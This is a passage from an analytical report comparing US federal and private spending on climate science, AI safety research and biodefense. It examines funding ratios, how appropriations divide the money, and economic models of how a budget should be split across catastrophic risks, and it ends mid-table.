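The $15 million for the AI center is so small that minor accounting choices change the ratio a lot. For example, Gates and Szakal show that NIST's budget office puts the center at $11.0 million. Using that figure raises the highest ratio from 877 to almost 1,200, even before adjusting for inflation.

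Future funding could just as easily lower the ratio. The House bill to write the center into law would authorize $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 through 2032, according to Roll Call. The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called this insufficient and offered an amendment for $100 million a year. He withdrew it and said nobody could yet know exactly how much the center needed.

| Yearly funding for the AI center | Climate science dollars per AI dollar |
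|---|---|
| $11 million, NIST's figure for 2026 | 384 |
| $20 million, authorization in the House bill | 211 |
| $28 million, request for 2027 in NIST's presentation | 151 |
| $100 million, withdrawn amendment | 42 |

An increase of $89 million would cut the ratio from 384 to 42 while changing federal R&D by less than 0.05 percent. Adding the same amount to climate science would raise its total by only about 2 percent.

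The $100 million estimate is also uncertain, because the grant sample behind the 12 percent was small. With a margin of error of 5 percentage points either way, it ranges from $56 million to $136 million, so climate science would get between 31 and 75 times as much as AI safety.

#### Which pairings compare like with like

The lowest ratio, 6 to 1, compares a narrow count of climate funding with a broad count of AI funding. GAO's $632 million climate figure includes nothing from NSF, while the $96 million extrapolated for AI is all NSF money. This mismatch is serious because NSF reported $792 million for global change research in fiscal 2023, more than the entire GAO figure.

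The highest ratio has the opposite problem. It compares government-wide spending on clean energy projects, foreign aid and climate science with the budget of one AI testing center. A comparable AI figure would also need to include what agencies spend on making their own AI systems safe and on helping other countries do the same, but nobody has counted either.

By the two narrow counts, climate spending is 42 times AI safety spending, or 56 times after adjusting for inflation. This is a better comparison because both counts leave out relevant grants from general programs. But the auditors' climate figure includes about $203 million for NASA satellites and instruments, and AI safety has no comparable hardware. Excluding that money lowers the ratio to 29 to 1, or 38 to 1 after adjusting for inflation. The AI center also mostly does testing, while the climate programs mostly collect data and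 build models.

The ratio of climate science funding to the broad AI count is also 42 to 1. Both figures include grants from programs with wider aims, and both cover some unrelated work, such as soil research in the climate figure and fairness research in the AI figure. The main omission from the AI count is the Pentagon's AI safety research, which is unreported. If that research came to a tenth of the core AI budget at the Pentagon's advanced research agency, the ratio would fall to about 32 to 1.

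The two pairings both give 42 to 1 by coincidence. Still, for the government as a whole, a range of roughly 30 to 1 to 60 to 1 is easier to defend than the highest or lowest ratio in the table.

The most comparable figures come from a single agency and year. For fiscal 2023, NSF's $792 million for global change research was about 8 times the $96 million extrapolated for trustworthy AI, and both figures include grants from general programs. The gap is smaller than for the whole government because much of the climate crosscut goes to agencies with satellites and laboratories, such as NASA. The ratio therefore reflects university research better than federal spending as a whole, and it depends on the extrapolation.

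### Comparisons for the whole world

The philosopher Toby Ord has estimated that the world spends on the order of $100 million a year on reducing existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilization). Ord and colleagues cited the estimate in 2021 when they called for more British research, and noted that it is less than yearly spending on ice cream.

The estimate is given only as "on the order of," so it would still be correct if the actual amount were $30 million or $300 million. It is plausible only as a narrow count of work aimed specifically at existential risk. A count of everything that might reduce the risk would be many times larger because of American biodefense alone.

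Private funding seems to have grown quickly between 2014 and 2022. Open Philanthropy's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2014) put the combined budgets of groups working on catastrophic risks in general at a few million dollars a year. The two largest, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had about $1.1 million each. By 2022, Open Philanthropy and the Future Fund, a foundation that closed later that year, were together spending hundreds of millions of dollars a year on catastrophic risks.

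Ord's figure is now out of date for government spending too. Britain's AI Security Institute and the American testing center, both founded after 2021, together have about $105 million a year, though not all of it is for work on existential risk.

The comparison with ice cream is true but not very informative, because it holds under nearly every definition of the spending and so can't help a reader choose between them. People around the world spend tens of billions of dollars a year on ice cream, so the comparison would still hold if Ord's estimate were 100 times too low. It would even hold for the broad American counts of climate and biodefense spending, which total about $25 billion.

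Open Philanthropy's "few million dollars" covered only groups that worked on catastrophic risks as a whole, not on one risk such as pandemics. The foundation guessed that some government bodies also worked on several risks, but it had no idea how much they spent. For the same year, the president requested $6.7 billion for civilian biodefense. Treating the few million dollars as total spending on catastrophic risks would therefore miss more than 99.9 percent of the money.

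#### Climate finance against AI safety grants

Online discussions of AI risk sometimes include much larger ratios. One compared about $500 billion a year in climate-related finance with the $140 million that Open Philanthropy had given for AI risk, and concluded that climate received around 10,000 times as much.

Dividing $500 billion by $140 million gives about 3,600. But this compares one year of spending with the total grants for all years. If the grants had been spread evenly over five years, they would have come to $28 million a year, and the ratio would be nearly 18,000. The claim of 10,000 would be right if the yearly grants were $50 million.

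The mismatch between the two figures is a larger problem than the arithmetic. Climate finance includes loans and private investment in projects such as wind and solar farms, from which investors expect a profit. The AI figure covers one foundation's gifts and leaves out governments, companies and other donors. A closer comparison would be between charitable grants for climate research and charitable grants for AI safety research. Alternatively, the AI figure could include what AI companies spend on safety.

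The grants were also an uncertain measure of safety research. Most of the money went to OpenAI, which then had only a small safety team, and to a Washington research center that dealt more with competition between countries. Counting only technical safety research would give a total below $140 million and raise the ratio again. These errors don't cancel out in any predictable way, so the 10,000 figure isn't usable even as a rough estimate.

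#### The reply from biodefense

Some writers extend such comparisons to all the other catastrophic risks. One asked readers to imagine that society spent $1 million a year on climate change instead of $1 trillion, and said the other risks were at least that badly neglected. The usual reply is that governments have spent billions on biodefense and devote enormous attention to preventing nuclear war and the spread of nuclear weapons.

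This reply is correct about the totals. The United States spent $12.1 billion on biodefense in 2022, about 12,000 times the imagined $1 million. Even American spending on AI risk, broadly counted, is about $100 million, or 100 times that amount.

But the reply doesn't show that the money is well targeted at preventing catastrophe, and those who make it often concede this. Much biodefense spending goes to threats such as anthrax, which would not cause a pandemic. Both sides can therefore be right, because one counts spending more narrowly than the other.

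The budget of the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, can mislead in a similar way. It covers the cost of administering the treaty, not what member countries spend on protection against disease. The budget is small, comparable to that of a McDonald's restaurant, partly because the members disagree about what the treaty should do, so more money would not necessarily solve the problem.

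### A checklist for reading a comparison

These questions apply to any claim that one risk receives many times as much as another.

1. **Do both figures cover the same length of time?** Divide any total for several years by the number of years before comparing it with a yearly budget.
2. **Are they from the same stage of the budget?** The president's fiscal 2024 request for climate science was $5.1 billion, 22 percent more than Congress had enacted for 2023.
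3. **Whose money is it?** A figure for one government or foundation can't stand in for the whole world.
4. **Is all of it research?** Deployment, stockpiles and foreign aid can make up most of a large total.
5. **Is the research protective?** Climate science and all federal AI research each receive about $4.2 billion. Anyone who compared those totals would find a ratio of 1 to 1, because most of the AI money goes to building or using the technology.
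6. **Are both counts narrow, or both broad?** Check in particular whether both include grants from general programs.
7. **Who decided what to include?** An agency's own figure, an auditor's count and an extrapolation from a small sample deserve different amounts of trust.
8. **How much would one more program change the answer?** If adding a single $10 million item nearly halves the ratio, quote a range instead.

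## Why the money is divided this way

As CRS points out, the United States government has no central fund for research. Each agency drafts a budget for its own mission, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) reviews and revises it, and Congress votes on the money in separate bills. Analysts add up the total for research, or for a single risk, only afterward, so no official decided that climate science should get about 42 times as much money as AI safety research.

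### Separate bills

Nine of the 12 regular appropriations bills that Congress considers each year contain most of the research money. A subcommittee in each chamber drafts each bill. Research on a single risk is often spread over several bills, alongside unrelated programs.

| Appropriations bill | Relevant research | Examples of other spending |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce, justice and science | Climate science at NASA, NSF and NOAA; AI testing at NIST; NSF grants on AI and nanotechnology | The census, federal law enforcement |
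| Energy and water | Climate modeling, clean energy | Nuclear weapons, dams |
| Labor, health and education | Most biodefense research, at NIH and BARDA | Grants to schools |
| Defense | Chemical and biological defense, DARPA's AI research | Weapons, military pay |

The full appropriations committee in each chamber gives every subcommittee a fixed total. The House total for commerce, justice and science in fiscal 2027 is $77.34 billion, $670 million less than in 2026, according to ASME's *House Appropriators Advance FY 2027 Research Agency Cuts*. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026) lists both NOAA and NIST in that subcommittee's bill, so climate science and AI testing compete for the same money. To add $50 million for AI testing, the subcommittee would have to take it from NOAA, the FBI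 or something else in the bill. It couldn't take it from vaccine research at NIH, because a different bill funds NIH, along with grants to schools.

When the committees set the total for each bill, they are choosing between broad areas of government. The House totals for 2027 add up to 13 percent more than in 2026, but the cuts fall mainly on domestic programs, including public health, according to the American Action Forum's *A FY 2027 Appropriations Progress Report*. A member who votes for those totals is unlikely to be comparing pandemics with AI.

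OMB is in the best position to make such comparisons, since it reviews every agency's request. Before taking office, its director, Russell Vought, wrote a chapter of the conservative plan Project 2025 that proposed confining the Global Change Research Program to a smaller advisory role, partly because the program's work made looser regulations harder to defend in court, according to Scientific American's *Why Trump Axed a Bedrock U.S. Climate Program*. The president's 2027 request includes nothing for research on wind, solar and hydrogen energy, which received $480 million in 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2026). These decisions about climate and energy were deliberate, but there is no public sign that OMB weighed them against spending on other catastrophic risks.

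GAO found in 2017 that even for a single type of risk, biological threats, the government had no way to use information about the threats to set budget priorities across agencies. After the White House issued a biodefense strategy, GAO warned in 2020 that agencies could still fall back into "traditional mission stovepipes", with each focusing on its own programs.

### The pull of last year's budget

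Because no one compares the risks, each budget tends to start from the previous year's. *A Theory of the Budgetary Process* (Davis, Dempster and Wildavsky, 1966) examined the budgets of 56 civilian agencies from 1947 to 1963 and found that two simple rules described most of them well. An agency asked for a roughly constant percentage of its last appropriation, and Congress granted a roughly constant percentage of the request. If an agency asks for 10 percent more than its last appropriation each year and Congress grants 95 percent of the request, its budget grows by 4.5 percent a year (1.10 × 0.95 = 1.045).

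Two programs whose budgets grow at the same rate keep the same funding ratio, however the original gap arose. A large gap closes only if the smaller program grows much faster. Even if climate science stayed at $4.2 billion and the $15 million for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation doubled every year, the center would need just over eight years to catch up.

The 2025 budget was a much better guide to research funding in 2026 than the president's request. The president asked for drastic cuts, but Congress kept the five largest research agencies within about 3 percent of their 2025 levels, according to CRS. NSF received 124 percent more than the president had requested and 3 percent less than the year before.

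Large changes do happen. In *The Politics of Attention* (2005), Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner found that federal budget categories since the Second World War had many tiny changes, a few huge ones, and fewer moderate ones than a normal distribution would produce. They argue that this is because policymakers can attend to only a few subjects at once, so they leave most budgets nearly alone until something forces a subject onto the agenda. Any explanation of how the money is divided therefore has to account for both the jumps and the long periods of stability.

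### What the laws required agencies to count

Congress passed a coordinating law for global change research in 1990, for nanotechnology in 2003, and for AI in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2021, which became law on January 1, 2021. That act also created the yearly biodefense analysis. The laws differ in the spending figures they require.

| Subject | Required figures |
|---|---|
| Global change | Every element of each agency's research, its part of the agency's request, and whether it contributes to the program directly or indirectly |
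| Nanotechnology | Budgets by agency and by component, plus a figure for work on ethical, legal, environmental and other societal concerns |
| AI | A summarized budget, broken down for six departments and agencies |
| Biodefense | All requested funds by agency and by purpose, with an explanation of how each program serves the national strategy |

None of these laws started the spending. Congress noted in the *Global Change Research Act of 1990* that significant federal research was already under way. The nanotechnology initiative was about three years old when Congress gave it a legal basis, and agencies had begun reporting AI totals before the AI law passed. The government had already funded biodefense for decades. The laws therefore explain which spending analysts can count much better than they explain how much is spent.

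The climate law's coordinating committee can issue guidance and comment on agencies' budget estimates, but it can't move money between agencies. The law's requirement for a yearly public spending report has lapsed, and the United States Code's *Global Change Research* (2023) lists that section as "omitted". The section on budget coordination remains in force, so agencies must still list their global change research when they submit their budget requests to the president, who must identify those items in the budget. An administration that published no crosscut would therefore have trouble arguing that the law no longer requires any count of this spending.

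Nanotechnology has a safety figure largely because Congress asked for one. The *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003) required a separate amount for societal concerns, including "artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity". The United States Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2020) has no similar requirement for AI. It lists safety among the subjects for a strategic plan and requires an advisory committee to assess whether agencies are addressing it adequately. But the yearly budget report needs only departmental totals, so the committee has no official safety figure to use.

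Agencies had to report how much they spent on nanotechnology safety research, but this did not stop the spending from falling. The 2003 law authorized about $3.7 billion for five agencies over four years, including $25 million, or 0.7 percent, for the Environmental Protection Agency. Those authorizations ended in fiscal 2008 and several bills to renew them failed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative*. The reporting requirement had no end date, so agencies kept publishing the safety figure as it fell. Maynard and other critics could therefore argue over a specific amount, which is harder to do for AI.

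Of the four laws, the biodefense law has the strictest written requirements. The United States Code's *Biodefense analysis and budget submission* requires a detailed explanation of each program, yet OMB's first analysis didn't list the programs. Biodefense probably got stricter reporting than AI in the same act because the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense had campaigned for a crosscut for years. Its director, George (2023), told Congress that the analysis fulfilled one of the commission's recommendations. George (2025) later testified that other recommendations became law through separate farm, intelligence and pandemic preparedness acts, much as Congress spreads biodefense funding across separate bills.

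### Sudden events

The political scientist John Kingdon interviewed federal health and transportation officials for *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He concluded that a crisis can create a brief opportunity for change, but usually only if someone already has a proposal ready and the politics are favorable.

The anthrax letters of 2001 fit this account best. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, spending on defense against biological weapons nearly quadrupled in a year. Civilian biodefense funding was still above $5 billion a year a decade later, though there had been no second attack on that scale. The letters also affected what the government bought, and anthrax still accounted for more of the stockpile's cost than any other disease in 2025.

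The size of an event does not determine the response, since COVID-19 produced a much smaller lasting increase in funding than its scale would predict. Congress spent large emergency sums but did not enact President Biden's $88.2 billion request for future preparedness. The pandemic may have helped the crosscut become law, since Congress passed it in the first year of the pandemic, but the proposal was already several years old and a spending table costs almost nothing. *Biodefense in Crisis*, a review by the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, found that the country remained at catastrophic biological risk.

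In 2026, the release of Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5, two AI models with strong cyberattack abilities, caused a similar rush of attention. The White House set up a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve summoned bank chiefs, according to the Institute for Progress. Weeks later, the agency that protects critical infrastructure still had no access to Mythos. Calls to fund AI testing grew, including the withdrawn House amendment for $100 million a year.

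The administration had already prepared the president's larger request for the testing center when the new models appeared, so the models can't explain it, and Congress has yet to enact an increase in response to them. This may be a delay, since agencies start work on a budget more than a year before they can spend it. The request for fiscal 2028 will be the first that the administration can prepare with these models in mind from the start.

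Disasters explain climate funding poorly. A hot, dry summer in 1988 helped bring global warming to national attention two years before the climate law. But after inflation, the crosscut was almost the same in 2020 as in 2010, even though Hurricanes Sandy and Harvey, two of the costliest storms in American history, struck in between. Nanotechnology had no disaster. The 2003 law was mostly about industrial competitiveness, and Congress included safety provisions as a precaution.

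### Constituencies and facilities

Much of the climate budget pays for projects that are hard to stop once they have started. NASA accounted for 42 percent of the 2023 crosscut, and a satellite takes years to build and then needs staff to operate it and process its data. The money goes to universities, contractors and laboratories across the country, so their representatives in Congress have reasons to defend it whatever they think about climate change.

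The arguments lawmakers made against the 2026 cuts support this explanation. Patty Murray, the senior Democrat on the Senate Appropriations Committee, said the cuts would help foreign competitors and kill "thousands of good jobs" (Eos, *Science Escapes Largest Cuts in Latest Budget Bills*). The Republican majority on the House committee also resisted, passing a 2027 science bill that makes significant cuts but rejects the deepest ones. Congress also rescued a federally funded ocean research network (Mulkey, 2026, *One federal research network got a reprieve. Others may not*).

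The administration closed the Global Change Research Program's coordination office within days. The office had no laboratories and only a few dozen staff, which may have left it with little political support. But the administration could also cancel the office's contract by itself, whereas it needed Congress to cut NASA's appropriation, so legal protection may matter as much as political support.

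A cruder version of the explanation is that climate scientists exaggerate the danger to win grants. In *The Big One*, a review of Posner's *Catastrophe*, Parson (2007) criticized Posner for accepting this claim. Parson argued that a serious effort to cut emissions would bring more money for energy technology, not for climate science. The official counts for 1993 to 2004 fit this argument, since reported technology funding grew much faster than science funding.

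Constituencies are a better explanation for why research budgets survive than for why they were created. They also protect agencies more than particular research subjects. When Congress restored NSF's budget, for example, it saved the agency's AI and nanotechnology grants along with its climate grants. AI has powerful supporters in industry and universities, but most of them want money for developing and using the technology. This helps explain why so little of the $4.2 billion the government reports for AI research goes to safety.

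Events can also have more effect on policy when an organized constituency is ready to respond. In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland found that earthquakes led to more sustained policy work than hurricanes did, partly because seismologists and engineers were organized and had proposals ready. Biodefense had such a community in military and public health laboratories in 2001, while AI safety had a much smaller one in government when the new models appeared in 2026.

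### Posner's explanation

Posner explains the neglect of catastrophic risks through psychology, economics and politics. In *Coping with Catastrophic Risks*, published by Project Syndicate, he uses the example of a tsunami that kills 250,000 people about once a century, or an average of 2,500 a year. A politician who prevents it will probably get no credit, because it is unlikely to happen while they are in office. If the yearly probability is *p*, the chance of at least one such tsunami in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 1 percent a year, the chance is 3.9 percent over a four-year term and 63 percent over a century.

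Posner (2008), in *Public policy towards catastrophe*, used the 2005 flood in New Orleans as an example. Army engineers had put the yearly chance of such a flood at 0.33 percent, which implies a chance of almost 10 percent over 30 years but only 1.3 percent over a four-year term.

Voters seem to reinforce this incentive. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared disaster spending with presidential election results by county. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for preparedness, even though each dollar spent on preparedness saved an estimated $15 in later damage. This voting pattern could also explain why costly storms did not raise climate research spending.

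Posner also argued that officials have so many duties that they ignore risks below some threshold, and that most people have trouble thinking about small probabilities. *Thinking about the indeterminate*, in Issues in Science and Technology, quotes him as saying this means "only that human mental capacity is limited", not that people are stupid. His other reason is that countries may wait for others to pay for protection that benefits everyone, which economists call free riding.

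Of these reasons, free riding explains the division least well. Climate change is the standard example of the problem, yet it receives the most research money of the four risks. Short terms of office don't explain the division very well either, because the worst effects of climate change are also decades away. Limited attention is a better explanation. It fits the low spending on AI safety before 2023 and the near absence of research on self-replicating machines, which nobody has seen. It also fits biodefense, where a small but frightening attack led to billions in funding.

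Posner also treats low spending as neglect, though it may partly reflect a judgment about timing. Parson found Posner's general framework thin and unevenly applied. Parson also noted that Posner had quickly set aside self-replicating machines and superintelligent AI because they would need decades of scientific progress. A budget official who agreed in 2004 had a reason to spend almost nothing on either, even without bias or bad incentives. That reasoning has held up much better for nanotechnology than for AI.

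Asteroids, Posner's favorite example of neglect, later became a partial exception to his theory. He complained in the Project Syndicate article that NASA spent only $4 million a year mapping dangerous ones. By fiscal 2014, the budget for finding and tracking them had grown to about $40 million, and part of the increase came before a meteor injured more than a thousand people in Chelyabinsk, Russia, in 2013. Congress had set NASA a target in 2005 of finding 90 percent of near-Earth objects at least 140 meters across, and astronomers already knew how to look for them. Lawmakers could see what the money would buy and measure progress, even though the chance of an impact during their time in office was tiny.

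## Whether the division is justified

By the broad counts, climate science gets about 42 times as much federal money as AI safety research. Whether that is too much depends on how much good an extra dollar would do in each field, which economists call its marginal value. A government gets the most from a fixed budget when the marginal value is the same in every field. If that value is higher in AI safety than in climate science, moving money from climate science to AI safety increases the total benefit until the two values are equal.

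The average value of past spending can be a poor guide to whether the division is justified. The first billion dollars spent on climate research may have done enormous good, and the next million may still do only a modest amount.

### The rule in numbers

Suppose the benefit from spending *x* on a risk is *w* ln *x*, where *w* is a weight that reflects how much good research on that risk can do. With a logarithm, each doubling of spending adds the same benefit, so going from $1 million to $2 million does as much good as going from $1 billion to $2 billion. The marginal value is the derivative, *w*/*x*. Setting it equal for climate and AI gives

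*w*(climate) ÷ *x*(climate) = *w*(AI) ÷ *x*(AI), so *x*(climate) ÷ *x*(AI) = *w*(climate) ÷ *w*(AI).

The best split is proportional to the weights, so a spending ratio of 40 to 1 is right only if the weights have the same ratio. The table applies this rule to the $4.3 billion that climate science and AI safety receive together by the broad counts.

| Climate's weight if AI's is 1 | Value of the next AI dollar, in climate dollars | Best amount for climate ($ millions) | Best amount for AI ($ millions) |
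|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.42 | 4,257 | 43 |
| 42 | 1 | 4,200 | 100 |
| 10 | 4.2 | 3,909 | 391 |
| 1 | 42 | 2,150 | 2,150 |

Someone who gives climate 100 times the weight of AI should want to cut funding for AI safety research by more than half, but someone who gives it 10 times the weight should want to nearly quadruple that funding, even though this would mean cutting climate science funding by about 7 percent.

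This result depends on the convenient assumption that the benefit grows with the logarithm of spending. If the benefit grows with the square root of spending instead, returns diminish more slowly, and the best spending ratio is the square of the ratio of weights. A split of 42 to 1 is then right when the weights are only 6.5 to 1. If returns diminish faster, so that the benefit is −*w*/*x*, the same split requires weights of 1,764 to 1. Nobody has measured the curve for any of the four risks. Real budgets also change in steps, because some projects, such as satellites, are useless if only half built.

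### What goes into a weight

A weight combines the probability of the harm, its size, and how much research can reduce it. Economists express the effect of research as an elasticity, the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. For small changes in spending,

weight = probability × harm × elasticity.

Here are three invented risks.

| | Probability over a century | Harm if it happens | Elasticity | Weight |
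|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, likely and moderate | 90% | $20 trillion | 0.05 | $900 billion |
| B, unlikely and extreme | 3% | $3,000 trillion | 0.01 | $900 billion |
| C, like B but hard to study | 3% | $3,000 trillion | 0.0002 | $18 billion |

Consider three hypothetical risks, A, B and C. A and B should get equal budgets, although the expected harm from B is five times as large. A should get 50 times as much as C, even though C is as dangerous as B. A large gap in spending is therefore not by itself evidence of a mistake, and an equal division could be badly wrong. Self-replicating machines may be a real example of C, because researchers have no such machine to study.

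Whether the division is justified also depends on which harms are counted. Parson pointed out that the worst outcome may not contribute most to the expected loss. For climate change and bioterrorism, disasters well short of the end of civilization could contribute more because they are much more likely. A comparison that counts only human extinction gives climate change much less weight than one that includes decades of drought.

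### What AI companies spend

The rule applies to everyone's spending, so money from companies can lower the value of the next public dollar. This matters most in AI safety, because private budgets there are now far larger than the government's.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published some of the few available figures. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public track how AI developers allocate their computing power. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6 percent of its AI R&D computing from July 13 to 20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

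Converting this to dollars takes some guesswork. The company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, but that figure also includes the cost of running its models for customers. The table shows what 6 percent would come to for different R&D shares of that spending.

| R&D share of computing costs, assumed | Safety computing per quarter | Safety computing per year |
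|---|---|---|
| 5% | $30 million | $120 million |
| 25% | $150 million | $600 million |
| 50% | $300 million | $1.2 billion |

Even the lowest of these yearly amounts, which leaves out salaries, exceeds the broad federal count of $100 million. One company probably spends more on AI safety than the United States government does. Adding $1.2 billion to the AI side would bring the ratio of 42 to 1 down to about 3 to 1, but a fair comparison would then have to include private climate research too.

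These amounts come from a single week, and Anthropic itself decided what counted as safety work. Some of that work also improves the product, since customers want a model that follows instructions. The amounts don't cover other companies, which may devote a larger or smaller share to safety.

Private research also can't replace all public research. A company chooses problems that matter for its own models and may keep the results to itself. It also benefits when its models test well, so governments have reason to do their own testing however much companies spend. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, reported that the largest AI companies had weakened key safety commitments as their models improved. Anthropic got the institute's best grade, a C+, and three companies failed, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities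 grow* (2026). The grades cover much more than research, but they suggest a government would be unwise to count on companies to maintain their present level of voluntary spending.

### Rules instead of research

A government can also reduce a risk without paying for research. Posner's main proposal on climate change was a tax on emissions, to push companies to develop cleaner technology themselves. Parson thought this was roughly right but short on detail. He considered bioterrorism even less a matter of spending, because most proposals involve police powers, security rules and limits on who may do certain research. The main drawback of those measures is the loss of civil and scientific liberties rather than the expense, and a budget comparison doesn't show that loss.

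Rules could also redirect private money toward AI safety. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, modeled a company that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research, and serving customers. A regulator can require the company to devote more to safety. Taking that computing power from capability research delays new abilities and gives safety researchers more time, while taking it from customers doesn't change when new abilities arrive. In the baseline version, shifting computing power from customers to safety, mostly early on, cut the probability of catastrophe from 75 percent to 51 percent. Where the initial probability was 25 percent, it fell to 14 percent.

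These percentages depend on Gan's assumptions about how quickly safety research yields benefits, so they aren't forecasts. The model still illustrates how a rule could greatly increase safety research while adding almost nothing to the federal research budget. With such a rule, a low public budget could be reasonable, but the United States has no rule setting a minimum share for safety.

Regulation and research also depend on each other. An inspector can't enforce a limit on dangerous AI abilities without a reliable test for them, and developing that test takes research. Deployment and research depend on each other too. Once solar panels are cheap, an extra dollar may cut emissions more if it is spent on installing them than on improving them, but earlier research helped make them cheap. A climate research budget can therefore be large enough while spending on deployment is too small.

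### Researchers and harmful research

More money produces more research only if there are qualified people to do it. Suppose 300 people are qualified for a kind of safety research and each costs $300,000 a year, for a total of $90 million. If the budget doubles to $180 million but only 30 more people qualify in the first year, the cost per researcher rises to about $545,000 and the amount of research rises by only a tenth. The extra money adds little that year, even if the research is very valuable, so spending it on training would do more at first than spending it on projects.

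It is unclear how serious this limit is for AI safety. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) roughly estimated that the companies' safety staff might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred people. That could reflect a shortage of candidates or of jobs. NIST committed only three-quarters of its 2025 AI money that year, which might mean it had trouble expanding quickly. But the National Science Foundation turns down most proposals, so it could probably fund some more safety projects without finding new researchers.

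Public money can also add to a risk. By the broad count, the government spends $4.2 billion on AI research, of which about $100 million is for safety. The other $4.1 billion is 41 times as much, so if each dollar of it added, on average, 1/41 of the risk that a dollar of safety research removed, the effects would cancel out. In that case, a government worried about AI might achieve more by changing what the $4.1 billion funds than by adding to the $100 million.

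This concern is probably too harsh on most of the $4.1 billion. Much of it applies existing methods to medicine and other sciences, and private companies do most of the work on the most capable models. Anthropic's computing bill for one quarter is more than twice the government's yearly total for AI research, so federal grants may barely affect how fast those models improve. The concern is stronger in biology, where scientists still modify pathogens to make them more transmissible, lethal or resistant to treatment, as Shulman and Thornley note in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* Stopping one such experiment could both reduce the risk and save money.

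### Posner's calculation and Parson's test

The equal-value rule shows how to divide a budget but not how large it should be. In *Catastrophe*, Posner approached that question by working backward from what the government already spent:

implied yearly probability = yearly spending ÷ loss if the catastrophe happens.

Posner imagined a bioterrorist attack that killed 100 million Americans. At $7 million per life, the loss would be $700 trillion, which he raised to $1 quadrillion to cover other damage. Dividing annual spending of about $2 billion by that loss gives an implied probability of 2 in a million. Posner thought the real probability was much higher, in which case the government should spend more.

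Parson checked the numbers and supplied estimates where Posner had given none.

| Risk, with spending around 2004 | Yearly spending | Loss | Implied yearly probability | Estimated yearly probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-kilometer asteroid | $4 million | $3 quadrillion | 1 in 750 million | 1 in 250,000 |
| Abrupt climate change, as corrected by Parson | About $5 billion | $67 trillion, less if decades away | About 1 in 10,000 | Between about 1 in 100,000 and several in 10,000 |
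| Bioterrorism | $2 billion | $1 quadrillion | 1 in 500,000 | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 |

Correcting the climate figure made a large difference, because Posner had counted roughly $2 billion for climate science but left out about $3 billion for technology. Using the full amount, Parson concluded that climate spending might be about right or might need to rise up to tenfold. The shortfall for bioterrorism was at least fiftyfold. If the method's results are accepted, an additional dollar would be better spent on biodefense than on climate.

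It can't be taken quite at face value, because Posner compared total spending with the total expected loss and ignored what extra spending would achieve. Parson put the problem in a formula. Let *E* be yearly spending, *L* the loss, and *P* the probability, which falls as spending rises according to *P* = *kE*⁻ᵃ. The exponent *a* is the elasticity. The sum of spending and expected loss, *E* + *PL*, is lowest when

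*E* = *a* × *P* × *L*.

Posner's method in effect assumes that *a* is 1, so that 1 percent more spending always cuts the risk by 1 percent. The probability used in the formula should also be the one at the best level of spending, not the current level. For bioterrorism, Parson's lowest probability gives an expected loss of $100 billion a year when the government was spending $2 billion. If *a* is 1, the government should raise its spending to about $14 billion, which would reduce the expected loss to about $14 billion. If *a* is 0.02, the $2 billion was already the right amount. If spending doesn't reduce the risk at all, the government should spend nothing.

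Parson tolerated this flaw when the numbers being compared were very far apart. For asteroids, where the estimated probability was thousands of times the implied one, he found the case for more spending persuasive. He was much less tolerant of Posner's decision to value a life at one-hundredth of the usual amount when the chance of death is below one in a million. Nothing in the research on how people treat small risks supports this reduction, and removing it would strengthen the case for protection.

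### Shulman and Thornley's calculation

Shulman and Thornley start from forecasts instead of current spending. They want to show that governments should spend more on preventing catastrophes even if those governments place no value on future generations. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people and take their main probabilities from Toby Ord: over a century, 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for nuclear war.

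| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Risk over a century | 1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) | 17% |
| Risk over a decade, if constant | 1 − 0.83^(1/10) | 1.85% |
| American lives saved by cutting the decade's risk by 0.1 percentage points | 0.00055 × 330 million | 181,500 |
| Value at $7 million per life | 181,500 × $7 million | $1.27 trillion |
| Value today, if the benefit comes in ten years and the discount rate is 7 percent | $1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰ | $646 billion |

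The 0.00055 is 0.1 percentage points multiplied by five-ninths, the chance that a given person dies in a catastrophe that kills 5 billion of 9 billion people. Shulman and Thornley's proposed package of measures passes the test because they expect it to cost less than $400 billion over the decade. Many of their inputs are cautious. For example, Shulman and Thornley use the Transportation Department's lowest value for a life and count only American deaths. With the department's main value of $11.8 million, a 3 percent discount rate and a 0.5-point cut in the risk, which they consider more realistic, the benefits are over 20 times the costs.

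The weak point is the assumption that the package would cut the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine a thousand possible versions of the next decade and to accept that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one. They have no data to support this judgment, though it sounds modest. The package would break even if it cut the risk by about 0.06 points, or roughly 3 percent of the total. If the real risk is a tenth of Ord's estimate, the package would have to remove about a third of it to break even.

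The contents of the package are as interesting as its total. The listed costs come to about $320 billion:

| Part of the package | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|
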